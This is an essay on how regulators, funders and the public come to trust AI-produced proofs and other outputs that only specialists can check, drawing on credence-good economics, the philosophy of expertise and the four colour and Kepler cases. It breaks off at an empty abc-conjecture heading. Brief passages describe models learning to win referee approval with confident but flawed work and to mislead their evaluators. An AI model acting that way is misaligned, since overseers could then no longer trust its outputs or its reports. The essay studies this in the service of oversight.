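# Expert intermediaries in the oversight of AI outputs that only specialists can check

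## What an expert-only AI output is and who vouches for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs, computer programs and protein designs that only a few specialists can check. An *expert-only output* is a result whose correctness, meaning or safety only a small group of specialists can assess. Everyone else with a stake in such a result, including regulators, funders, journalists and often the staff of the company whose system produced it, depends on what those specialists report. How confidence in these outputs forms and goes wrong is a question for AI oversight, but much of the useful thinking about it comes from older philosophical and economic work on experts.

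The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows the parts involved. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge therefore published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, though nobody was going to read all of that either. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared their full confidence in the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson updated a blog post that day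 to report the verification, and most people who now believe the theorem presumably do so because of such reports.

The *producer* is the AI system together with the developer or user who releases its output, in this case Claude, Alpöge and Anthropic. An *intermediary* is a person or body that checks or interprets an output for people who cannot do so themselves, as the Lean and Mathlib communities did. A *principal* is whoever relies on the intermediary's report, such as the public, a regulator or a funder. The *trust chain* is the sequence of people and tools through which confidence in an output passes from the producer to the principal, here the checking programs, the communities' statement and the press. Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, uses "knowledge intermediaries" in nearly this sense and calls the trust they produce "external trust". Williams has in mind people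 who pass information on, whereas an intermediary for an expert-only output often has to check it as well.

Who counts as a specialist depends on the output and the question. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI models, whose workings may be opaque to their developers, to scientists in the field or to ordinary users, for different reasons. A number theorist who has never used Lean and a Lean programmer who knows no number theory are both outsiders to the Riemann proof.

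A *proof assistant* is a program, such as Lean or Rocq, in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that the checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer does this because there are so many steps. A *specification* is the formal statement of what a theorem claims or what a program must do. The computer checks the proof or program against the specification, so it does not catch errors in the specification itself.

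### Four judgements

An intermediary who vouches for an output may mean that it is correct, that it means what its producer claims, that it matters, or that it is safe to use. In ordinary speech, "verified" can cover all four claims. Checking each one takes different knowledge, and a person who is excellent at one may be no better than a layman at another.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a proof of problem 728 in the online collection of Paul Erdős's problems. He had obtained it from Aristotle, an AI system that writes its proofs in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the proof settled one version of the problem, but the website's wording was vague and nobody was sure that this was the version Erdős had intended. Participants in the site's forum worked out the intended version, and Barreto then asked an AI model whether the argument could be extended to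 it. A proof assistant could certify the first proof, but working out what Erdős meant took people who knew his work.

A verification engineer can prove that a program for calculating drug doses computes the formula in its specification for every possible input. A clinical pharmacist has to judge whether the formula suits a child with failing kidneys, but probably could not follow the engineer's proof and does not need to. The expertise is divided differently for a designed protein. A structural biologist may establish that the protein folds as intended and binds its target, but not know whether a patient's immune system will attack it or whether publishing the sequence would help someone make a toxin.

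Judging importance takes yet another kind of knowledge. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Others confirmed it in the proof assistant Isabelle within a day. But Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved were obscure and needed only simple variations on known techniques. The paper lists the unit distance conjecture, about points in the plane exactly one unit apart, among the exceptions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a screening of 700 Erdős problems listed as unsolved, in which an AI system and human experts found answers to 13, eight of which were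 already in the literature.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people understanding, and that 17 million lines of code fall short of that standard. They would put more weight on understanding than on correctness. One can accept much of this and still want to keep the four judgements separate. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another argument needs it to be true, and the Lean check bears on whether it is. The Lean community's statement certifies the theorem and its proof and leaves the explanation of the new ideas to later work.

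Claims about what a result means can also change as people repeat them. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. De Toffoli and Duede describe this as a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Liu writes that it is not the unforced Millennium Problem. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) places the result under two of Clay's statements of the problem, C and D, and restricts it to the version with a force. Someone who knows how Clay words the problem can reconcile these descriptions, but other readers will come away with quite different ideas of what OpenAI achieved, depending on which description they read.

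### Too few checkers, and the same few checkers

The shortage of people who can make these judgements takes two forms, which call for different remedies. The first is a *capacity bottleneck*, where there are too few checkers for the volume of output. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. By Liu's account about half were unverified at release; within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Earlier in the year, nine mathematicians had verified and explained OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Nine readers for each of the 372 families would mean 3,348 assignments. Most of the results would need fewer readers, but those readers also have their own work to do.

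Machine checking reduces the work left for experts but does not eliminate it. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out the tests that a reader should run on AI-generated Lean code before believing it. Nobody had yet run them systematically on much of the October release. Buzzard also observed, in a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, that of 290 OpenAI theorems with accompanying Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that all the code did, and someone still had to compare the code with the papers to find out.

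A *trust bottleneck* exists where everyone's belief rests on the same few people, so that one error or conflict of interest spreads to all who rely on them. It can arise even when there is no backlog. The Riemann proof received more attention in a day than most theorems do in a decade, and the Lean community took care to spread the checking widely. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains that they used several because a bug in one will hopefully be absent from the others. One of the programs was `con-leche`, which Breitner had only just created (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). If the verdict had rested on that program alone, the public would have depended on a few months of one person's work to keep a false theorem from being accepted. Still, the organisations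 that certified the proof also build and maintain Lean, and many of the people able to contradict them belong to the same community. Nothing suggests that their role in Lean biased them, but a principal outside that community has no easy way to tell.

The number of checkers can therefore be misleading. Suppose that each of three referees would miss a certain flaw one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three learned the subject from the same textbook, and the flaw is a lemma that the textbook gets wrong, the chance that all three miss it is close to one in ten, and adding a fourth referee with the same training hardly reduces it. This is *correlated error*, the tendency of checkers to miss the same mistake because they share training, methods or information. It also makes the two bottlenecks harder to relieve together. The quickest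 way to add capacity is to recruit the existing checkers' colleagues and students, which does little for trust, while an independent second reading takes up scarce experts' time on work that somebody has already done.

### Approval as a training signal

AI developers act on specialists' approvals, so a mistaken approval can do more than create the kind of mistaken belief that science has always lived with. Developers release systems partly based on outputs that specialists have approved. They can also use those outputs to train the next system, in which case any errors the specialists missed become examples of good work in its training data.

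The share of approved outputs that are wrong depends on both the checkers' skill and the share of wrong outputs they receive. Suppose checkers approve every correct output and one in ten of the wrong ones. If half of what they receive is correct, about one approved output in eleven is wrong. If only a tenth is correct, nearly half of the approved outputs are wrong, even though the checkers are just as careful. An intermediary with a good record on human work, where authors filter out most of their own failures, may therefore do much worse on large numbers of unfiltered AI outputs.

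Repeated refereeing adds to the risk of approving a flawed proof. Liu describes Rethlas, an open-source system in which one AI agent writes a proof and another referees it, repeating until the referee reports no critical errors and no gaps. Sensibly, the referee starts afresh each time and never sees the reasoning that led to the proof, so that reasoning cannot sway it. But any procedure that stops at the first approval gives a flawed proof many chances to pass. If a referee overlooks a fatal flaw in two per cent of cases, independently each time, then fifty flawed attempts have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one approval, even without any intent to deceive. Liu notes that such systems can also generate training data. The effect can then accumulate, because a model rewarded for approval will come to produce more of whatever wins approval, which may be sound reasoning or may be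 a confident style and a flaw in a place where referees seldom look. Some models have learned to mislead their evaluators, as the later discussion of AI-assisted checking explains.

### Credence goods, and where the comparison fails

Economists have studied a similar problem for half a century. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. They were extending an earlier classification of goods that buyers can judge before paying, such as clothes, or by using them, such as wine. With a credence good such as car repair, a driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair may never learn whether a cheaper one would have worked.

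*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) explains that later writers split the idea in two. In the first version, which includes the car repair, buyers can tell how well the good serves them but do not know what they needed. In the second, they know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. The standard example is dolphin-safe tuna, which tastes like any other tuna. Expert-only outputs mostly resemble the second version. For example, a foundation that has funded a proof cannot tell whether it is correct just by having it.

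Buyers' ignorance has measurable effects. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. They also describe institutions that limit the harm, such as separating doctors from pharmacies so that the person who prescribes a drug doesn't profit from its sale. In the 2011 experiment, with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues compared two remedies. Liability obliged sellers to provide a good that met the buyer's need. Verifiability let buyers confirm which good they had received, though not whether they had needed it. Theory predicted that either remedy would make the market efficient, but in the laboratory liability had a large effect and verifiability had at best a minor one.

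The experiment gives only weak support to the conclusion that AI developers should be liable for faulty outputs and that disclosure matters less, though that conclusion may be right. The seller in these models is the expert, like a mechanic who knows what is wrong with the car, and the danger is that he will lie about it. The producer of an expert-only output may not know whether it is correct, as OpenAI did not for about half of its October manuscripts, and in that case honesty does not protect against errors. Liability might still help by giving producers a reason to check before they publish. The basic model also leaves out the intermediary, since it has only a buyer and a seller. A referee does not sell the proof, and whatever might bias the referee's judgement (a salary, early access to a model, a friendship) is not part of the price of the good.

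A car repair also concerns one customer, whereas everybody relies on the same proof, so a single check can serve every principal or, if careless, mislead them all. The buyer's ignorance is sometimes temporary, too. Anybody with enough computing power can rerun the check on the Riemann proof, so on that narrow question the proof is no longer a credence good. Elsewhere, the materials needed for a second check are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83 per cent came with their code, but only 38 per cent with the random seeds or execution records that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. For the rest, a principal who doubts the intermediary can do little except find another one.

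## How outsiders can judge specialists whose work they cannot check

Outsiders who choose an intermediary must judge a person whose work they cannot check. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Philosophers still disagree about how well outsiders can do this, and whether it matters if they can't.

### Believing for reasons one cannot assess

In his influential paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig asks how people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence. Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons for believing it, such as knowing that the expert has done the research. Hardwig concludes that the layperson's belief is rational, even if the layperson could never do, assess or follow that research.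 Otherwise people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could master a smaller share of the evidence.

However, B's reasons concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of such appeals is therefore sound only if it ends with somebody who has the evidence. The Riemann proof is a difficult case for this condition. Nobody is going to read its 17 million lines, so the chain ends in checking programs, and the people closest to those programs can vouch for them but have not followed the argument.

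Hardwig does not think an outsider can escape dependence on a specialist by investigating them. Asking other experts about the specialist only gives the outsider more experts to depend on. The outsider can also raise an objection, but only people with the specialist's training can tell whether it is a good one. The outsider may, however, properly question the specialist's honesty or motives. Hardwig observes that such suspicions matter less among peers, because peers can test the argument for themselves.

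Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for. Mathematicians depend on each other too, although in principle anyone with the patience can read a proof. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that they often have to judge a theorem indirectly, without access to its proof. They also use other people's results in their own work without checking the details, a practice that *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* examines. Some take precautions. Diversity Reading List's *Epistemic dependence* summarises an argument by Andersen and colleagues that a mathematician protects her own work, and everyone else's, by relying on an unread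 proof only if several experts have checked it.

In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig called this trust "at least partially blind". Edouard Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, replies that scientists can do without trust. In Machery's sense, trusting a colleague means assuming that she has good reasons for what she reports, while relying on her means assuming only that she is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters although even they miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker relies on a stranger's uncertain directions but asks again when someone else comes along.

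Machery is writing about scientists, not the public, but a foundation could treat an endorsement of an AI proof as the hiker does, acting on it provisionally while looking for another reader. A regulator with one irreversible decision to make is less able to do this. On Machery's account, reliance must still be based on signs that actually indicate competence and good intentions, which leaves open what those signs are.

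### Goldman's five sources, tried on a new proof

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks Hardwig was too pessimistic. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman lists five possible sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including credentials), evidence of interests and biases, and past track records.

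Goldman's novice faces two experts who disagree, whereas a new AI proof usually has a producer who announces it, a few specialists who endorse it and no one who disputes it. Without a dispute, arguments and credentials lose most of their value as evidence, and evidence about interests loses the least. Agreement among readers is still useful if they worked independently, and track records are still useful in some cases.

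An outsider can first look at the specialists' arguments. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot judge whether it is true, and *exoteric* if he can. The steps of a proof are nearly all esoteric, so a novice cannot judge much of it by following them. He can instead watch how experts handle objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, that is some evidence of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debating. This comparison requires an opposing expert. Fluency is even weaker evidence when the producer uses a language model to defend its own output, because the model can answer any objection fluently, whether or not the answer is sound. A conceded error is more informative. When OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error, an outsider could learn something from the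 withdrawal without knowing where the error was.

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of stored agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that the holder has mastered their methods and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. An AI system holds no degree, so credentials can only help to choose the intermediary, and most were awarded for other work. A prize in number theory is little evidence that its holder can tell whether a formal statement in Lean matches the theorem in a paper. Reputation also determines what specialists look at. ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021) remarks that anyone can post a claimed proof of Goldbach's conjecture online, but that readers will probably ignore it unless the author is well known. A large AI company's announcements do receive attention, which a principal can easily mistake for approval.

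Outsiders can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can give the second group less weight without knowing any pharmacology. Similarly, a reader can ask who paid a mathematician to read a proof. If the payer has a stake in the result, the reader has reason to trust the mathematician's verdict less, but still doesn't know whether the proof is wrong. Looking at interests also helps little when a whole field shares a bias, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, because there is no unbiased expert to turn to.

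Goldman puts most hope in track records. He argues that novices can check some of an expert's past answers without being experts themselves, because a statement that only specialists can assess (an esoteric one) can later become one that anyone can assess (an exoteric one). Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that others lack, and is then also a credible judge of other experts.

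Few theorems get a public test that outsiders can follow. A counterexample comes closest, since checking the one to the Jacobian conjecture takes calculation but no great insight. Otherwise, outsiders mostly see failures, such as withdrawals, corrections and published refutations. Few failures were visible in the days after OpenAI's October release, but a low count of known errors is weak evidence of reliability when nobody has checked much of the work. A developer may also replace the system within months with one that has no track record.

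The intermediary's own record is even harder to obtain. Referees' reports are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many approvals later turned out to be mistakes. It is also unclear what they should count. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* argues that one measure of refereeing quality is circular because it compares a journal's decisions with those of other journals. Under that measure, a referee who misses the same errors as every other referee would get a perfect score.

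### The arithmetic of agreement

The remaining kind of evidence is agreement among experts, which press reports of AI results cite most often. Goldman analyses it with Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert who has read a proof endorses it with probability 0.95 if it is correct and 0.20 if it is not. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, the *likelihood ratio*. If the odds start even, one endorsement raises them to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 0.83. Three independent endorsements raise them to about 107 to 1 (4.75³), a probability of about 0.99.

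For two experts X and Y, the combined likelihood ratio has two factors. The first is X's own ratio, 4.75. The second is

P(Y endorses | X endorses, proof correct) ÷ P(Y endorses | X endorses, proof wrong).

If Y simply repeats X, both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1 and Y's endorsement changes nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 40 per cent of the time, provided that rate is the same whether or not the proof is correct. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The probability therefore stays at 0.83 however many endorsements go back to the same reading.

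Most real colleagues are influenced by each other's judgments but don't simply copy them. Suppose that the second and third readers have seen the first one's favourable report, and that each then endorses a correct proof with probability 0.98 and a wrong one with probability 0.80. Each of their endorsements multiplies the odds that the proof is correct by only 1.225. It would take eight such endorsements to add as much evidence as one from an independent reader.

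| Endorsements | Starting from even odds | Starting from one chance in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Three that repeat one reading | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| One, then two readers who have seen the report | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Three independent | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column is more realistic for unfiltered AI output, where most attempts may fail. In that column, a proof with a single endorsement is still more likely wrong than right, and the difference between three readings and one reading reported three times is much larger.

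In this example, a refusal to endorse is stronger evidence than an endorsement. A reader refuses to endorse a correct proof with probability 0.05 and a wrong one with probability 0.80, so a refusal divides the odds that the proof is correct by 16. Two independent endorsements and one independent refusal raise the probability that it is correct from 0.5 to only about 0.59. An outsider who hears that most specialists approve should therefore ask whether any of them read the proof and refused to endorse it.

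Readers can lose independence without copying each other. Those who have never met but learned from the same faulty textbook also push the second factor towards 1. An outsider can find out whether the readers saw each other's reports, but not what they all take for granted, so correlated error is hard for him to detect. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice with no information either way may presume that experts are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field so often have teachers and influences in common, and even novices know it. Goldman seems to be right about AI proofs, since the specialists able to read a given proof may have had the same few supervisors.

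Goldman allows that a second expert can start from the first expert's reasons and still be independent, so long as the second then looks for objections that the first never considered. A second reader of an AI proof adds little by using the first reader's report to decide which steps to skip, but may add a good deal by going straight to the steps that the report calls routine.

### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

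Goldman's track records help outsiders judge an expert when they can see whether the expert has succeeded. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* considers fields where they cannot. Nguyen calls a field *obvious* if it has tests whose results an ordinary adult can read, and *subtle* if it has no such test. Nguyen cannot follow an aeronautical engineer's reasoning but can see that planes rarely fall down, and so trusts the profession and its licences. Number theory is one of Nguyen's candidates for a subtle field, because to the inexpert eye a good proof looks just like "mechanically generated garbage".

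A subtle field may have links to an obvious one. Outsiders cannot test particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see that reactors run. A field that is both subtle and isolated is a *cognitive island*, where only experts can identify the experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. Number theory is probably not an island, since working encryption depends on parts of it. But this link supports the field as a whole and is little evidence for a particular new result. For example, banking websites worked before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis and would keep working if the proof were wrong.

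So a new proof can be an island for a while even if its field is not. Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful then, because the people who want it are rarely complete novices. A mathematician from a neighbouring area can notice that a colleague keeps raising points that she had missed but finds convincing on reflection. That gives her a reason to rank the colleague above herself, which agreement alone could not.

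Such partial experts risk what Nguyen calls a *runaway echo chamber*. Someone whose judgement is slightly off picks advisers who share the fault, and their agreement then makes it worse. This can happen without laziness or bad faith. An AI company would run the same risk if it chose outside referees by how well their verdicts matched its model's, and it would probably describe their agreement as validation.

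Nguyen also separates finding an expert for oneself from establishing a *public licence*, a way of picking experts that all parties to a dispute accept. On a cognitive island, where it takes expertise to recognize an expert, each side will pick its own. Mathematicians usually agree about who is competent and so avoid this problem, though the long dispute over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture is an exception.

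### Talking about a field without working in it

A journalist or regulator might hope to become a partial expert without training as a mathematician. The sociologist Harry Collins has done something like this in physics. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins traces his contact with the search for gravitational waves to 1972, when he began going from laboratory to laboratory to interview the scientists. He and Robert Evans later called what he had acquired *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a field as its members do without being able to contribute to it. Collins cannot perform the experiments or work through the mathematics, according to a review of their book in *American Scientist*.

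Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes a test based on Turing's imitation game, in which an expert questions several people, including Collins, and tries to tell from their answers who is the physicist. According to Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*, Collins often passes, while other scientists do badly, even astrophysicists from the laboratory next door. A regulator who asks a staff scientist from a nearby discipline to look over a proof may therefore get a less expert review than expected.

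Whether somebody like Collins can serve as a second check depends on what needs checking. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether a theorem is true, from secondary questions about what the evidence is and what leading researchers make of it. An interactional expert can be very good at answering the secondary questions. A reporter who knew how fluid dynamicists talk would have asked at once whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result assumed an external force. Such a reporter can also find the specialist who has doubts, and notice when a press release uses "verified" for a result nobody has verified.

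The same person adds almost nothing on the primary question of whether the specialists are right. Interactional expertise comes from conversation with the specialists, so if they are all wrong, the fluent outsider will usually be wrong too. Such an outsider is close to what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, someone who would accept the specialists' view whether or not it was true. Collins would probably expect this, since in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups* he sets aside what is true when explaining why scientists come to believe something. That is a reasonable method for a sociologist, but a principal wants to know whether the proof is correct.

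Most journalists have much less to go on than Collins had. In the report *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, Jon Kåre Time (2025) admits that journalists often cannot assess what expert sources tell them. Time cites the media scholar Matt Carlson's observation that a quotation can take the place of verification, because the source carries the burden of proof. When this happens, ten articles that quote the same mathematician provide only one endorsement.

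### Judging institutions instead

Outsiders may not need to judge individual specialists if they can judge the institutions that select and correct them. Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) partly takes this approach. Anderson asks laypeople to consider an expert's training and standing in the relevant field, any signs of dishonesty, such as misleading statements or undisclosed interests, and whether the expert submits to peer review and answers critics. Laypeople then check whether the experts who pass these tests agree. Anderson developed the criteria for climate change and argued that an ordinary citizen with internet access can apply them. Universities, journals and scientific bodies do much of the assessment, and the citizen only has to consult them.

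Climate scientists had decades to form a consensus, but specialists may have had only a weekend to assess a new AI proof. The peer-review criterion also fails to distinguish the Riemann proof, which dozens of people had checked by computer, from OpenAI's October manuscripts, half of which were unverified. No journal had refereed the manuscripts, or the proof when the Lean community endorsed it.

Consensus can mislead outsiders. Williams points out that dissenting experts sometimes accept an agreed statement for practical reasons once they feel they have had a fair hearing, and that their agreement is then no sign that the statement is true. Williams would prefer to have many human intermediaries who contest one another's claims. This is attractive where many are available, as with vaccines, but if only six people can read a proof, there are too few to challenge one another much.

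In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) assumes that overseers will fail. Laux noted that the draft of the European Union's AI Act demanded effective human oversight but gave little guidance on how to achieve it. Laux adopts the theory that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and limited terms, and derives six principles for people who oversee AI systems: they should justify their role, serve for limited periods, decide in groups, have limited powers, be open to legal challenge and appeal, and work transparently.

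Several of these would help an outsider who knows no mathematics. For Laux, justification includes testing whether overseers can do the job. An institution could insert known errors into the AI proofs that referees read and count how many they catch, which would replace the invented 0.20 above with a measurement. Group decisions guard against a single corrupt or careless member, but Laux warns that groups can also amplify their members' mistakes. The draft Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Laux thinks two are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling judgements, and would add a third.

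By Laux's own assessment, the six principles correct bad incentives more reliably than they correct incompetence, and limited terms may even reduce competence. Rotating auditors keeps them from growing too close to the company they audit, but each new auditor has to learn the work. Large accounting firms can accommodate this. But if only five people can read a proof, rotation soon returns to the first of them or brings in someone who cannot read it.

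## Proofs that few could check before AI

Mathematicians ran short of people qualified to check proofs decades before AI systems began to write them. A handful of specialists is often enough, as it was for Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles submitted a proof in 1993, the specialists who refereed it found an error, and Wiles repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, notes that the published proof ran to some 129 pages and took months to verify. With the four colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture and the abc conjecture, however, readers either could not finish checking the proof or could not agree about it.

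### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians took eleven years to notice that it was wrong. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a new proof that used more than a thousand hours of computer time.

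They supposed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map cannot exist. A group of adjoining countries, or *configuration*, is *reducible* if the smallest such map cannot contain it. This is usually because one could replace the group with something smaller, colour the new map with four colours and carry the colouring back to the original. A list of configurations is *unavoidable* if the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of them. An unavoidable list in which every configuration is reducible therefore proves the theorem.

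To show that their list was unavoidable, Appel and Haken gave every country with *k* neighbours a charge of 6 − *k*. If three countries meet at every corner, as one may assume, Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12. Appel and Haken then moved charge between countries by fixed rules. This keeps the total at 12, so some country must end up with a positive charge. They went through the ways this could happen by hand and found a configuration from the list each time. The list had more than 1,800 configurations, and computers tested whether each one was reducible.

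The argument for unavoidability filled over 400 pages of microfiche. Referees could in principle read it, and Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to check it. To check reducibility, referees could compare the computers' answers with those of other programs, but nobody could work through the cases by hand. The mathematics department at Illinois began stamping "Four colors suffice" on its post, and the public was told roughly the same thing.

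The hand-checkable part of Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem caused more trouble than the computer part. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student who had checked about 40 per cent of the unavoidability argument, found a significant error in it. Appel and Haken repaired the error, but rumours spread that the whole proof had failed, and in 1989 they published a corrected version as a book. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof and gave up. They reported that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully verified even the hand-checkable part. They found it easier to write their own proof, which used the same method with 633 configurations and still needed a computer.

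The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a more basic objection in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He called a proof *surveyable* if a mathematician can check it from beginning to end, and held that proofs had always had this property. No mathematician has surveyed the demonstration that every configuration on the list is reducible. People believe it because they believe the computers worked properly, which is an empirical belief, like a chemist's trust in an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has accepted a new idea of proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a colleague, Simon, so brilliant that they came to allow "Simon says" as a step in an argument. An appeal to a computer has the same form, though people have evidence that computers are reliable.

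Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability matters for checking whether something is a proof, but is not part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that a long hand calculation also rests on an empirical belief that the person doing it made no slip. Both replies seem right, but Tymoczko had noticed a real change. Outsiders had always relied on someone who had read the proof, and now specialists also had to believe it without reading it. De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about the Riemann proof descends from Tymoczko's, although they ask for understanding, while he asked that someone read the proof.

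In 2005 Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, announced a formal proof of the four colour theorem, developed partly with Benjamin Werner. They used Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. Gonthier started from the proof by Robertson and his colleagues and formalised both halves of it. He proved that the program for testing reducibility was correct before relying on its answers. People who doubted the theorem could previously question the programs that Appel and Haken's team had written solely for this proof. They now have to doubt Coq, which many other people use for other purposes. The proof is still no easier for a person to read through and check. Because Gonthier formalised a successor to the 1976 argument, he did not establish that every page of the original was sound, though this matters to few people.

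### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls in such a pyramid fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth showed how one might reduce the problem to a finite calculation, though one too large to carry out at the time. Thomas Hales announced in August 1998 that he had finished a proof along these lines, with help from his doctoral student Samuel Ferguson.

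Hales gave each ball in a packing a score based on how its neighbours sit around it. He designed the score so that any packing denser than the pyramid would have to contain a ball with too high a score. He then listed several thousand arrangements of neighbours that might reach such a score. For each one, a computer calculated an upper limit on the score by linear programming, a standard way of finding the largest value a quantity can take under given constraints. This took about 100,000 calculations. Hales submitted 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of programs and data.

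The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, appointed twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son. Over four years they held a seminar on the proof and checked many individual statements, all of which were correct. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that they would not be able to certify it later either, because they had run out of energy. Fejes Tóth expected mathematicians to meet this situation more often. He compared it to refereeing in experimental science, where a referee can test a paper for consistency but does not repeat the experiment.

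The referees honestly reported feeling 99 per cent certain of Hales's proof, and newspapers repeated the figure, but nobody had measured it. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and one contains a fatal error. Referees who check 200 steps at random will miss the error four times in five, and will truthfully report that every step they checked was correct. The panel did better because they knew where an error was likely to be. But an outsider could not tell how much of their confidence came from checking steps and how much came from trusting Hales on the rest because those steps were correct.

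The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal a year later. Hales wanted more than near certainty, and in January 2003 he had launched Flyspeck, a project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture. He guessed that it would take twenty years, but the team finished on 10 August 2014, after eleven and a half. Their account, published in 2017, has 22 authors. They used two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and checking the proof's nonlinear inequalities alone took about 5,000 processor-hours. During the project, Hales reorganised much of the argument, and he and his collaborators published a list of errors in the original, none of which invalidated the proof.

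Hales directed the check of his own theorem. In most fields this would be a serious conflict of interest, but it matters much less for a formal proof because other people can run the files and read the statement of the theorem themselves.

### The abc conjecture

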